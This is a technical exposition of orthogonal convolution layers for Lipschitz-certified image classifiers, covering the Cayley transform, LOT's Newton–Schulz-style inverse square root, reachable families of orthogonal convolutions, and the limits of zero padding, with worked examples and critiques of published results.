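We need the first block column of (I + B)⁻¹. Call its upper part X and its lower part Y. Multiplying I + B by this column must give the identity on top and zero below:

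(I + U − U*)X − V*Y = I,
VX + Y = 0.

The second equation gives Y = −VX. Substituting this into the first gives MX = I, where

M = I + U − U* + V*V.

M is called the Schur complement, the matrix that remains after we eliminate one block of unknowns from a block system. It has only c_in rows. Since the Cayley transform of B equals 2(I + B)⁻¹ − I, its first block column is

Q = (2M⁻¹ − I; −2VM⁻¹).

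If A = U − U* + V*V, then M = I + A and the upper part is (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, as in the square case. Unless V is zero, A is not skew-Hermitian and the upper part alone is not unitary. The lower part supplies the length missing from the upper part's columns.

M is always invertible. For any x, the real part of x*Mx is ‖x‖² + ‖Vx‖², because the skew-Hermitian part U − U* contributes only an imaginary number. This sum is positive unless x = 0, so M can't map a nonzero vector to zero.

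We can reuse the two-channel example above to test the formula. With one input channel, two output channels, and weights 0 and 1/2, we have U = 0, V = 1/2 and M = 1.25, so Q has the entries 2/1.25 − 1 = 0.6 and −1/1.25 = −0.8. These entries match the first column of the matrix we computed before, but this time we inverted a single number instead of a 2 by 2 matrix. For the first layer of an image classifier, with three input and 32 output channels, the formula inverts a 3 by 3 matrix at each frequency, while padding would require inverting a 32 by 32 matrix.

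When the layer reduces the number of channels, the code transposes W, applies the formula and transposes the result back. The rows of Q are then orthonormal, so QQ* = I. Whether the layer reduces or increases the number of channels, the matrix it inverts is n × n, where n is the smaller of c_in and c_out.

*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) rates the Cayley layer as exactly orthogonal but with only partial support for changing the number of channels. It groups the layer with LOT and SOC as methods that handle such changes by inefficient padding or by dropping channels. This is correct about the Cayley layer's result, since the columns are those of the padded matrix. But the published code avoids the inefficiency because it never builds or inverts that matrix.

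### Does the layer stay orthogonal on a computer?

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. Trockman and Kolter therefore measured the ratio of output length to input length, ‖conv(X)‖/‖X‖, for their layer. It stayed between 0.99999 and 1.00001 before and after training. Even ten layers that each stretched an input by a factor of 1.00001 would stretch it by a factor of only about 1.0001 in total, which would reduce a certified radius by about 0.01%.

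Layers that reduce the number of channels are an exception, since their ratio can be anywhere between 0 and 1. For a random input, it is close to √(c_out/c_in), or about 0.71 for a layer that goes from 64 channels to 32. Such layers are common because these networks use invertible downsampling in place of strides, so a strided layer from 32 channels to 64 becomes a layer from 128 to 64.

The ratio of output length to input length is a limited test, since each measurement covers only one input. For a random input, the squared ratio is close to the average of the layer's squared singular values. If half of the singular values were 1.2 and the other half 0.75, the ratio would be very close to 1, although the layer would stretch some inputs by 20%. The proof rules this out for the Cayley layer, provided the code follows the formula.

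Programming errors occur in this field. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library of orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers with systematic tests. For small inputs, the tests build the convolution's full matrix and compute all its singular values. For larger inputs, they use faster spectral methods that have been checked against the full computation. The tests allow deviations of 0.0001 to 0.005 from the required singular values, depending on the method. A deviation of 0.005 in each of ten layers could add up to about 5%, far more than the rounding errors that Trockman and Kolter measured. The library offers the Cayley transform for fully connected layers, but its main convolutions don't use the Fourier transform, so these tolerances don't measure the Cayley convolution's error.

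The tests also uncovered an error in the Householder activation function, published in 2022. Its original version lacked a factor of 1/√2, so it could stretch distances by a factor of √2. In a network with ten such activations, the true Lipschitz constant could be as high as 32 instead of the assumed 1, and the certificates would be wrong even if every convolution were orthogonal. After Boissin and colleagues restored the missing factor, all the singular values lay within 0.00001 of 1.

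## How does LOT orthogonalize with an inverse square root?

LOT keeps the singular directions of each frequency matrix and sets all its singular values to 1. Let V now be the frequency matrix of the stored kernel at one frequency. The layer replaces it with

W = (VV*)^(−1/2) V.

Suppose first that V is square and invertible. Then (VV*)^(−1/2) is the inverse of the positive definite square root of VV*, and W is unitary because

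WW* = (VV*)^(−1/2) · VV* · (VV*)^(−1/2) = I.

The singular value decomposition shows how V changes. Write V = PΣR*, where P and R are unitary and Σ is diagonal and holds the singular values. Then VV* = PΣ²P*, its inverse square root is PΣ⁻¹P*, and

W = PΣ⁻¹P* · PΣR* = PR*.

W keeps P and R but replaces Σ with the identity. It is called the polar factor of V, by analogy with the polar form of complex numbers. The factorization V = (VV*)^(1/2) W splits a matrix into a size and a unitary part, just as z = |z|e^{iφ} splits a number into a size and a phase. With a single channel, W is V/|V|.

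For a case with two channels, take a 1 by 1 kernel that adds the second channel to the first:

V = (1, 1; 0, 1),  VV* = (2, 1; 1, 1),
(VV*)^(−1/2) = (2, −1; −1, 3)/√5,  W = (2, 1; −1, 2)/√5.

V has singular values of about 1.62 and 0.62. W has perpendicular columns of length 1 and rotates the pair of channels by about 27 degrees.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Controllable Orthogonalization in Training DNNs*, used the same formula for ordinary weight matrices. It gives the polar factor of V, which is the orthogonal matrix with the smallest sum of squared differences from V. They extended it to convolutions by reshaping the kernel into a matrix, but this does not make the convolution orthogonal. For this reason, *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) leaves their method out of its comparison, though its technical appendix credits them with the orthogonalization in LOT. LOT avoids the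 problem by applying the formula at every frequency.

Rescaling V by a positive number α has no effect on W, because it multiplies the inverse square root of VV* by 1/α, cancelling the α in front of V. So unlike with the Cayley transform, small weights don't keep the layer near the identity, and LOT doesn't need a learned scale. It doesn't need to centre the kernel either, because shifting the stored kernel multiplies V by a number of modulus 1 at each frequency. W is multiplied by the same number, so the orthogonal kernel shifts by the same amount.

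### An inverse square root from matrix products

Huang and colleagues avoided computing W by decomposing VV* into eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every frequency, because the gradient of that decomposition contains the terms 1/(λ_i − λ_j), where λ_i and λ_j are eigenvalues. These terms blow up when two eigenvalues come close. In LOT they would blow up before the first update, because most layers start with V = I, where all the eigenvalues are equal.

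LOT instead uses an iteration from Lin and Maji (2017), in *Improved Bilinear Pooling with CNNs*, who needed matrix square roots for a different kind of image classifier. They began with a classical scheme, the Denman–Beavers iteration, which finds the square root of a matrix A and its inverse together. It starts from Y₀ = A and Z₀ = I and repeats

Y_{k+1} = ½(Y_k + Z_k⁻¹),  Z_{k+1} = ½(Z_k + Y_k⁻¹).

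Y_k converges to A^(1/2) and Z_k to A^(−1/2). Each step needs two matrix inverses, which graphics processors compute inefficiently. Lin and Maji replaced each inverse with an estimate. Newton's method improves a guess G for the inverse of a matrix M by turning it into G(2I − MG). Y_k is a reasonable guess for the inverse of Z_k, so the estimate of Z_k⁻¹ is Y_k(2I − Z_kY_k). Putting this into the formula for Y_{k+1}, and the matching estimate into the formula for Z_{k+1}, gives

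Y_{k+1} = ½Y_k(3I − Z_kY_k),  Z_{k+1} = ½(3I − Z_kY_k)Z_k.

These steps contain only matrix multiplications. Lin and Maji found them about ten times faster on a graphics processor than a singular value decomposition.

The iteration carries two matrices for numerical stability. According to *MatRL* (2025), which searches automatically for such algorithms, Newton's method applied directly to the square root becomes unstable when the largest eigenvalue of A is more than nine times the smallest. For A = VV*, this means that the largest singular value of V is more than three times the smallest. Coupled iterations avoid the instability because A appears only in the starting value.

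The Denman–Beavers iteration converges for any positive definite A, but the version that replaces its inverses with multiplications is guaranteed to converge only if ‖I − A‖ < 1, where the norm is the largest singular value. For A = VV*, this condition means that all the singular values of V lie strictly between 0 and √2.

LOT meets the condition by dividing V by √‖VV*‖_F, where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This rescaling does not affect W. If the singular values of V are σ₁, …, σ_c, the divisor equals (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_c⁴)^(1/4), which is at least as large as the largest of them. After the division every singular value is at most 1, and as long as none is zero, ‖I − VV*‖ is below 1. Dividing by the largest singular value would be ideal, but finding it takes the kind of decomposition that LOT is meant to avoid.

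Huang and colleagues introduced this divisor to speed up an earlier version that divided by ‖V‖_F. If V has c equal singular values, they start at c^(−1/4) with the new divisor and c^(−1/2) with the old one. For 32 channels, they start at 0.42 instead of 0.18, and the iteration needs five steps instead of eight to bring them above 0.9999.

### The layer's algorithm

LOT surrounds the image with zeros before the transform and trims the result afterwards. Apart from that, the layer works as follows.

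1. Take the Fourier transform of every input channel and of the stored kernel, which gives an input vector and a matrix V at each frequency.
2. At each frequency, divide V by √‖VV*‖_F.
3. Set Y₀ = VV* and Z₀ = I, and run ten steps of the coupled iteration.
4. Compute W = Z₁₀V and multiply the input vector by it.
5. Apply the inverse Fourier transform and keep the real part.

Step 2 of the pseudocode in the *LOT* paper has a plain transpose. For complex matrices this must mean the conjugate transpose, because VVᵀ can be zero when V is not. For example, V = (1, i) gives VVᵀ = 1·1 + i·i = 0.

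During training, the gradient passes back through all ten steps. After training, W no longer changes, so the layer computes it once and stores it.

### The effect on one singular value

The iteration acts on each singular value separately. The columns of P are eigenvectors of both Y₀ and Z₀. Adding or multiplying matrices that share these eigenvectors preserves them, so they are also eigenvectors of every later Y_k and Z_k. Let σ be a singular value of the rescaled V, and let y and z be the matching eigenvalues of Y_k and Z_k. Initially y = σ² and z = 1, and each step multiplies both by (3 − zy)/2, so y always equals σ²z.

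The matching singular value of Z_kV is x = zσ, which starts at σ. Since zy = z²σ² = x², one step changes it to

x(3 − x²)/2.

*Cost-free Spectral Estimation for Adaptive Newton–Schulz in Matrix Optimizers* (2026) proves the same reduction for a wider family of iterations and notes that x − 1 is the relative error of the inverse square root. So if a singular value is 0.9 after some step, the inverse root is 10% too small in that direction.

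The table follows two starting values through the ten steps that LOT uses.

| Step | Start at 0.5 | Start at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.869 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.051 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.114 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.252 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.529 |

The iteration converges very quickly when x is close to 1. If x falls short of 1 by a small amount e, the next value falls short by about 1.5e², so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with every step. Convergence is slow when x is far below 1, because the factor (3 − x²)/2 is never more than 1.5. A small singular value therefore grows by at most half at each step, and by a factor of at most 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, in ten steps. It has to start at about 0.036 or higher to end above 0.99 after ten steps.

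Starting values that small can arise when one direction dominates the matrix. Huang and colleagues tested convergence on a 64 by 256 matrix of random numbers with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The common mean produces one singular value of about 384, while the others should be roughly 8 to 24 according to random matrix theory. After rescaling, the smallest singular values start near 0.02 and reach only about 0.86 after ten steps. The iteration converged faster when they subtracted the mean of each row before orthogonalizing, which removes the dominant direction, but LOT's algorithm does not include this step.

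An older algorithm by Björck and Bowie applies the same map as LOT, x(3 − x²)/2, to every singular value. The appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* describes the algorithm, which repeatedly replaces a matrix M with M(I + ½(I − M*M)), or equivalently ½M(3I − M*M). If both methods start from the same rescaled V, they give the same matrix after every step in exact arithmetic. BCOP usually uses the Björck–Bowie algorithm to orthogonalize the small matrices from which it builds its kernels.

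### Unequal numbers of channels

If the layer has fewer output channels than input channels, V has more columns than rows. VV* is then a c_out × c_out matrix and is usually invertible, so the same formula gives WW* = I.

If the layer has more output than input channels, VV* has at least c_out − c_in zero eigenvalues, so the inverse square root in the formula does not exist. The iteration still works because it never divides by an eigenvalue. For a zero eigenvalue, y stays at 0 and z grows by half at each step, so Z_k does not converge, but the final multiplication by V removes those directions. The nonzero singular values still tend to 1, which gives W*W = I.

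Huang and colleagues checked this on a random 64 by 32 matrix. The square root of the sum of squared entries was 0 for WᵀW − I and 5.66 for WWᵀ − I. The second value is √32, the smallest possible, because at least 32 of the 64 eigenvalues of WWᵀ must be zero.

*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* writes LOT's formula as V(V*V)^(−1/2), which also equals PR* when V is square and invertible. This form avoids the zero eigenvalues in layers that increase the number of channels, because V*V has only c_in rows, but they still occur in layers that reduce it.

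A square V can also have a singular value of zero. In the two-channel example from the Cayley transform, V = (0, 0; 1/2, 0) has singular values 1/2 and 0. LOT turns it into (0, 0; 1, 0), which copies the first input channel into the second output channel and discards the second input channel. The Cayley transform turns the same stored kernel into a rotation. An exact zero is unlikely in training, but a singular value close to zero behaves almost the same way over LOT's ten steps.

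### What happens if the iteration stops early?

LOT always stops after a fixed number of steps, so its certificates need a bound on how far the layer can stretch an input at that point. Theorem D.1 in the *LOT* paper gives one for a square V. If δ = ‖I − VV*‖ is below 1, then after k steps

‖Z_kV‖ ≤ 1 + (‖V‖/σ_min) · δ^(2^k),

where σ_min is the smallest singular value of V. The exponent 2^k doubles at each step. If the singular values of V run from 0.5 to 1, then δ = 0.75 and ‖V‖/σ_min = 2, so the bound is 1.2 after three steps, 1.02 after four and 1.0002 after five.

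For badly conditioned matrices, the bound is much too loose to give a useful certificate. If the singular values run from 0.01 to 1, δ is 0.9999, and after ten steps the theorem guarantees only that the layer stretches inputs by a factor of less than about 91.

A lemma that the paper uses to prove the theorem gives a much better result. Lemma D.3 follows the eigenvalues of (VV*)^(1/2)Z_k, which are the numbers x from above. They start between 0 and √2, and its proof shows that the map x(3 − x²)/2 sends every number in that range to a positive number no greater than 1. We can verify the upper limit by factoring the distance to 1:

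1 − x(3 − x²)/2 = (1 − x)²(2 + x)/2.

The right-hand side is never negative when x is positive, so the iteration cannot overshoot 1. After rescaling, the singular values in LOT start at or below 1 and stay there. In exact arithmetic, the layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz no matter when the iteration stops, so the certificates do not depend on convergence. With too few steps, though, the layer is not orthogonal and shrinks some inputs. An input along a direction whose singular value started at 0.01 loses almost half its length.

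The proof of Theorem D.1 also shows that every singular value is at least √(1 − δ^(2^k)) after k steps, though the theorem does not state this bound. For a singular value that starts at 0.01, the bound is 0.31 after ten steps, while the actual value is 0.53.

Huang and colleagues deliberately stopped the iteration early. They wanted better accuracy in ordinary networks and used the number of steps to control how orthogonal a layer was. Five steps usually worked best in networks without residual connections, and two in networks with them. They also trained image generators and scored them by a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. In one of these experiments, two steps scored 20.75, compared with 23.31 for spectral normalization, and more steps made the score worse. They suggested that full orthogonality restricts what a network can represent. These networks were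 not certified, so the results do not show how many steps are best for certified accuracy.

### Convergence in a trained network

The *LOT* paper measured the largest singular value of Z_kV for every LOT layer in LipConvnet-20, a network with 20 convolutional layers. The value was below 1 in every layer, and above 0.9999 after eight steps of the iteration. The paper concludes from this that the network is 1-Lipschitz and that the iteration converges well.

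The measurement supports the first conclusion, which already follows from Lemma D.3 in exact arithmetic. It supports the second only for the largest singular value, which starts closest to 1. The divisor √‖VV*‖_F is at most c^(1/4) times the largest singular value, where c is the smaller of the two channel numbers, so the largest singular value starts at c^(−1/4) or more. With c = 1,024, it starts at 0.177 or more, and eight steps take it past 0.9999 whatever the weights are.

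The smallest singular value has no such minimum. A frequency matrix with singular values 1 and 0.01 would pass the same test at once, even though the smaller value would reach only 0.25 after eight steps. Checking whether LOT's layers are close to orthogonal would require measuring their smallest nonzero singular values, which the paper does not report.

The checks in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* have the same limitation. The first used power iteration to estimate the largest singular value of each linear layer after training. The second compared the spread of the outputs for a batch of images around their mean from one layer to the next, since a 1-Lipschitz layer cannot increase that spread. Both checks can detect a layer that stretches its inputs, but not one that shrinks them.

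### Rounding errors

The argument from Lemma D.3 assumes exact arithmetic, but the *LOT* paper reports that the iteration was sometimes unstable when it ran for many steps in 32-bit precision. For evaluation, LOT therefore converts the frequency matrices to 64-bit numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits instead of seven, runs the iteration once, and converts the result back to 32 bits. Training still uses 32-bit numbers, which doesn't invalidate the certificates because they depend only on the weights that the finished network uses.

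The paper does not explain the instability. One possible cause is that rounding can make a very small eigenvalue of VV* negative. If an eigenvalue that should be zero comes out as −10⁻⁸, the product zy, which should stay between 0 and 1, starts at −10⁻⁸, and each step multiplies it by at least 2.25. After ten steps it is only about −0.00003, which is harmless, but it passes −1 at around the 23rd step and diverges within a few more. With 64-bit numbers, an initial error of about 10⁻¹⁶ would take about 45 steps to reach −1.

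Layers that increase the number of channels are the most vulnerable to this, because their VV* always has zero eigenvalues. Lin and Maji guarded against it in their application by adding a small positive number to the diagonal of A. LOT's published algorithm doesn't include this safeguard, but errors of this size should stay small over only ten steps.

### The running example

The Fourier transform of the kernel (0, 1/2, 0, 0) has modulus 1/2 at all four frequencies. LOT divides each value by its modulus, which gives 1, −i, −1 and i. The inverse transform then returns the pure shift (0, 1, 0, 0), which turns the signal (8, 4, 2, 6) into (6, 8, 4, 2). The Cayley transform spread the same stored kernel over all four positions.

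For a single number, √‖VV*‖_F is the modulus, so the rescaling gives all four values modulus 1 before the iteration begins, and the ten steps leave them unchanged. Without the rescaling, the moduli would start at 0.5 and follow the middle column of the table, and the kernel would be (0, 0.688, 0, 0) after one step and (0, 0.999, 0, 0) after four.

The kernel keeps its single tap only because all four moduli are equal. By contrast, the stored kernel (1, 1/2, 0, 0) has moduli of approximately 1.5, 1.118, 0.5 and 1.118. LOT divides the value at each frequency by its modulus and returns approximately (0.947, 0.224, 0.053, −0.224), which has four nonzero taps.

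## Which orthogonal convolutions can each method reach, and how easily does each train?

With a large enough stored kernel, LOT can produce every orthogonal convolution. On a grid with an even number of rows and columns, these convolutions fall into 16 separate families, and the Cayley transform reaches only one of them. No continuous map can reach all 16, so LOT's map must be discontinuous, and it becomes very steep near some of the points where a frequency matrix has no inverse.

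### What the Cayley transform leaves out

The Cayley transform never produces the eigenvalue −1, but this matters little at most frequencies because large weights bring an eigenvalue as close to −1 as we like. For example, the stored kernel (0, 5, 0, 0) becomes approximately (0.010, −0.099, 0.990, 0.099), which is nearly a shift by two places. No stored kernel produces the exact shift, because that shift has the eigenvalue −1 at frequencies 1 and 3.

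The restriction is more serious at frequencies that are their own opposites, where the frequency matrix is real. In two dimensions, these are (0, 0), (n/2, 0), (0, n/2) and (n/2, n/2) for even n, and only (0, 0) for odd n. A real orthogonal matrix has determinant +1 or −1. Its non-real eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs whose product is 1, so the determinant is −1 exactly when the eigenvalue −1 occurs an odd number of times. The Cayley transform never produces a matrix with eigenvalue −1, so the determinant at these frequencies is always +1. Since the determinant changes continuously with the entries, the transform can't even approximate a matrix with determinant −1.

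For even n, the 16 families correspond to the possible signs of the four determinants. The Cayley transform reaches only the family in which all four are +1.

Some of the missing convolutions are very simple. Swapping two channels has the matrix (0, 1; 1, 0) at every frequency, with determinant −1. Li and colleagues' example, which leaves one channel in place and moves the other by one position, has determinant e^{−2πiu/n}. On a 32 by 32 grid, this determinant is −1 at u = 16, so the Cayley layer can't represent the convolution.

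### Repairing the determinant with signs

Trockman and Kolter point out that we can reach the missing matrices by multiplying the Cayley transform by a fixed diagonal matrix D whose entries are +1 or −1. Suitable signs exist for any unitary matrix Q. DQ is a Cayley transform exactly when −1 is not one of its eigenvalues, which means that det(I + DQ) is nonzero. Each sign appears in only one row of I + DQ, so averaging the determinant over that sign's two values gives the same result as setting the sign to 0. Averaging over all the signs therefore gives det(I) = 1, so at least one choice of D makes the determinant nonzero. For that choice, multiplying the Cayley transform DQ by D gives Q, because D² = I.

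The argument applies to each frequency separately. Using the same D at every frequency flips the sign of some output channels, which multiplies all four determinants by the same factor. This adds only one more family, in which all four determinants are −1. The layer that shifts one of two channels has determinants of both signs, so a shared D still can't produce it. Reaching all 16 families would require different signs at different frequencies.

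Gradient descent can't learn the signs because it works by small steps, and no values between +1 and −1 are allowed. An entry of 0.5, for example, would halve the length of a channel, so the layer would no longer be orthogonal. Trying every combination is impractical, since 64 channels allow 2⁶⁴ of them. Trockman and Kolter tested randomly chosen signs and found no improvement.

The MaxMin activation may explain this result. It sorts channels in pairs, so swapping the two channels of a pair beforehand does not change its output. If a layer's four determinants are all −1, one such swap makes them all +1 without affecting the rest of the network. Allowing layers with determinant −1 at every frequency therefore adds almost nothing to what a network with MaxMin can compute.

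Trockman and Kolter also repeated Li and colleagues' Wasserstein test of expressive power. The Cayley network reached 10.72, better than BCOP's 10.08, despite the missing families. Trockman and Kolter ran only one trial at each of four learning rates and kept the best result.

### How much of the space can a small kernel reach?

LOT can represent any orthogonal convolution, whatever its determinant. If W is unitary, then WW* = I and its polar factor is W itself, so storing the convolution's kernel is enough to reproduce it. The *LOT* paper presents this as an advantage over SOC, because the exponential of a real skew-symmetric matrix always has determinant +1.

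But the argument only holds if the stored kernel is large enough to contain W. With a 3 by 3 stored kernel, LOT can produce every orthogonal 3 by 3 kernel and some that spread over the whole grid. Together, these are a small part of all orthogonal convolutions, as we can see by counting dimensions.

Take c = 64 channels and n = 32. Of the 1,024 frequencies, 1,020 form 510 opposite pairs, and we can choose one unitary matrix freely for each pair. A unitary c by c matrix has c² = 4,096 real degrees of freedom. The other four frequencies each have a real orthogonal matrix with c(c − 1)/2 = 2,016 degrees of freedom. The total is

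510 · 4,096 + 4 · 2,016 = 2,097,024.

A 3 by 3 kernel has 9 · 64² = 36,864 weights, less than 2% of this number. Neither method fully uses these weights.

| Set of orthogonal convolutions | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| All, on a 32 by 32 grid | 2,097,024 |
| LOT with a 3 by 3 parameter | at most 36,863 |
| Cayley with a 3 by 3 parameter, top left weight at offset zero | 34,784 |
| Cayley with a 3 by 3 parameter, centred | 18,400 |

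LOT loses at least one dimension because rescaling the whole kernel has no effect. The Cayley transform depends only on the difference between the kernel and its transpose. In a centred kernel, eight of the nine weight matrices form four pairs at opposite offsets, and each pair affects the layer only through one matrix of 4,096 differences. The middle matrix adds 2,016 skew-symmetric degrees of freedom, for a total of 4 · 4,096 + 2,016 = 18,400. If the top left weight matrix is at offset zero instead, the other eight have no partners within the kernel and all their weights affect the layer, so centring the kernel nearly halves the number of dimensions.

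A larger stored kernel reaches more convolutions, but this does not always improve the network. In their residual networks, Trockman and Kolter found that a kernel size of 5 improved accuracy, while 7 and 9 were slightly worse.

### How strongly does the layer react to its weights?

Training also depends on how much the orthogonal matrix changes when the weights change slightly. For the Cayley transform, Q = 2(I + A)⁻¹ − I, so a small change dA gives

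dQ = −2(I + A)⁻¹ dA (I + A)⁻¹.

The inverse of I + A never lengthens a vector, so Q changes by at most twice as much as A. With a single channel and A = iθ, Q changes 2/(1 + θ²) times as fast as A. This factor falls from 2 at θ = 0 to 1 at θ = 1 and about 0.02 at θ = 10. Eigenvalues of Q close to −1 require large weights, so training slows as it approaches them.

Trockman and Kolter found training easier with the learned scale g. PyTorch's standard random initialization worked well, and only changing its variance by orders of magnitude made a significant difference.

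LOT's polar factor behaves differently. Write V = HW, where H = (VV*)^(1/2) has the singular values s₁, …, s_c of V as its eigenvalues. Since W stays unitary, the matrix K = dW·W* is skew-Hermitian. Differentiating V = HW and subtracting the conjugate transpose of the result gives

HK + KH = dV·W* − W·dV*.

Call the right-hand side R. In the basis of eigenvectors of H, the entry (i, j) of the left-hand side is (s_i + s_j)K_ij, so

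K_ij = R_ij/(s_i + s_j).

If two singular values of V are both 0.01, a small change to V in the directions they share changes W 100 times as much as it would if both were 1. With a single channel, adding 0.01i to V = 1 rotates W by about 0.6 degrees, while adding it to V = 0.01 rotates W by 45 degrees. The derivative of W with respect to V grows without bound as V approaches zero.

At the four real frequencies, K is real and skew-symmetric, so its diagonal entries are zero and the derivative grows without bound only when two singular values approach zero together. If just one passes through zero, the polar factor jumps. For example, LOT turns V = (1, 0; 0, 0.01) into the identity, but turns (1, 0; 0, −0.01) into (1, 0; 0, −1). This jump changes the determinant from +1 to −1 and moves the layer to another family.

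Any method that reaches every family must be discontinuous somewhere, because the stored kernels form one connected space and a continuous map would send them all to a single family. The Cayley transform is smooth everywhere, so it reaches only one family. LOT reaches them all but is discontinuous at some kernels.

LOT's ten iteration steps replace each jump with a steep slope. If a diagonal entry of the rescaled V moves from 0.01 to −0.01, the corresponding output moves from 0.529 to −0.529. The slope is at most about 58 for the rescaled matrix, compared with 2 for the Cayley transform.

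The *LOT* paper reports that its layers are highly non-smooth with respect to V and that deep networks have difficulty converging. It plots the loss of LipConvnet-20 along two random directions in weight space. Without a residual connection, the surface is rough for LOT and smooth for SOC. Small singular values of V are a plausible cause of the roughness, but this is inferred from the derivative, and the paper does not measure them at the rough points.

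The paper's explanation concerns SOC, whose exponential series starts with X + AX, the form of a residual connection. The Cayley transform has a similar expansion for small A, starting with I − 2A, so by the same reasoning it should also be smooth.

### LOT's two remedies

The first remedy is to initialize most layers at V = I. The paper makes an exception for "bottleneck layers where c_in = c_out", which it initializes randomly, but it probably means layers where c_in and c_out differ, since V can be an identity matrix only when they are equal.

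At V = I, all the singular values are equal, so the layer starts far from the matrices where the polar factor is unstable. It also starts in the family where all four determinants are +1, as the Cayley layer does. Training has to cross a singular matrix to reach any other family, and the paper does not report whether this happens. Layers that start at the identity may therefore rarely reach the extra convolutions that LOT allows.

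The second remedy is to average the layer's output with its input:

y = ½x + ½f(x).

Averaging halves the effect of any change in W. Like Trockman and Kolter's weighted average, it keeps the block 1-Lipschitz but does not keep it orthogonal. If f is the convolution alone, an eigenvalue e^{iφ} of W becomes (1 + e^{iφ})/2, which has modulus |cos(φ/2)|. A vector that W turns by 30 degrees keeps about 97% of its length. Ten such blocks in a row could reduce it to about 71% of its original length, so gradient attenuation can return.

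An averaged block turns an eigenvalue of −1 into zero. Every real orthogonal matrix with determinant −1 has this eigenvalue, so in the families that only LOT can reach, an averaged block maps at least one direction to zero.

Despite this loss, averaging helped. The *LOT* paper tested LOT and SOC with and without it on CIFAR-10, using LipConvnet-20.

| Layer | Averaged with input | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
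|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | no | 76.90% | 61.87% | 45.79% | 31.08% |
| SOC | yes | 76.97% | 61.76% | 45.46% | 30.29% |
| LOT | no | 77.16% | 62.14% | 45.78% | 30.95% |
| LOT | yes | 77.86% | 63.54% | 47.15% | 32.12% |

Averaging raised LOT's certified accuracy by 1.40 points at 36/255 and by more than a point at both larger radii, but slightly lowered SOC's at every radius.

### Does expressiveness explain LOT's lead over SOC?

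The *LOT* paper attributes LOT's better results to greater expressiveness and an unbiased parametrization. According to the paper, SOC is biased because it must keep its weights small so that a few terms of the exponential series are enough, and small weights keep its layers near the identity. LOT is unaffected by the scale of V.

The paper's main comparisons use averaging with LOT but not with SOC, so they can't separate this explanation from the effect of averaging. The table above can, because it also compares the two layers without averaging. When only LOT uses averaging, it leads by 1.67 points at radius 36/255. When neither layer uses it, LOT's lead is 0.27 points, or 27 of the 10,000 test images, and SOC is marginally ahead at the two larger radii. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, but the certified accuracy of Trockman and Kolter's Cayley network had a standard deviation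 of 0.36 points over five runs, so a lead of 0.27 points could easily be chance.

So at this depth, most of LOT's lead depends on averaging. LOT's lead is larger in the deepest networks, but the paper does not repeat the test there. The paper also shows images that maximize the activation of randomly chosen neurons, and describes LOT's as more meaningful than SOC's. This comparison was made by eye and gives little evidence about which convolutions a layer can represent.

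A separate comparison is more favourable to LOT. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* trained LOT and SOC layers in the same network of 26 convolutions, each with equal numbers of input and output channels. The paper lists no residual connections in this network. On CIFAR-10, LOT had higher certified accuracy than SOC at the two smallest model sizes, about 1.6 and 6.3 million parameters, even though LOT completed only about a fifth as many epochs at the second size in the fixed training time. LOT fell far behind at about 25 million parameters, where it completed 11 epochs in two hours and SOC completed 201.

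LOT can therefore outperform SOC without averaging, at least in small models, but the reason is unclear. SOC also starts from a skew-symmetric kernel, so with a 3 by 3 parameter it has no more dimensions than the centred Cayley layer, or about half of LOT's maximum. This difference in dimensions could explain why LOT outperforms SOC, but not why the Cayley layer has lower certified accuracy than SOC at both of these sizes.

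## What does reliance on circular convolution change?

The Cayley layer and LOT both orthogonalize a convolution that wraps around, so the right edge of an image is treated as adjacent to the left edge. Most image classifiers instead use zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros. Neither method can simply switch to zero padding, because the Fourier transform then no longer splits the convolution into one small matrix per frequency.

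### Zero padding mixes the frequencies

For a signal of four numbers, putting zeros beyond the edge changes the rows of the convolution's matrix to (k₀, 0, 0, 0), (k₁, k₀, 0, 0), (k₂, k₁, k₀, 0) and (k₃, k₂, k₁, k₀). Each row is still the row above moved one place to the right, but the last entry no longer returns to the front. The matrix is not circulant, so the waves f_u no longer pass through it unchanged in shape.

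The right shift (0, 1, 0, 0), which LOT produces from the running example, shows what happens to a wave. With wrap-around, the shift turns f₁ = (1, i, −1, −i) into (−i, 1, i, −1), which is −i times f₁. With zero padding, the first entry of the output is 0 instead of −i. The two outputs differ by the signal (i, 0, 0, 0), a single spike, and a spike contains every frequency in equal amounts. The zero-padded output is therefore

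−(3i/4)·f₁ + (i/4)·(f₀ + f₂ + f₃).

An input at a single frequency produces output at all four frequencies. For an n by n image with c channels, this mixing combines the n² separate c by c matrices into one matrix with c·n² rows, as large as the matrix the Fourier transform was used to break up.

Orthogonalizing with wrap-around and then applying the resulting kernel with zero padding does not work either. The Cayley transform turned the running example's single tap into the four taps (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2). With wrap-around, this kernel turns the signal (1, −1, 1, 0) into (1/2, −1/2, 3/2, −1/2), which has the same squared length, 3. With zero padding, the output is (1/2, −1, 3/2, −1/2), which has squared length 3.75. The layer stretches this input by about 12%, so a certificate that assumed a Lipschitz constant of 1 would be wrong.

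### Almost no zero-padded convolution is orthogonal

Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet prove in *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* that almost no orthogonal convolutions exist with zero padding, so a better algorithm would not solve this problem. Their result covers stride-1 layers whose output has the same height and width as the input, with a k by k kernel, k odd, and an image at least k pixels wide. If such a layer is orthogonal or semi-orthogonal, every weight outside the centre of the kernel is zero. The layer is then a 1 by 1 convolution, which can mix the channels at each pixel but can't combine neighbouring pixels.

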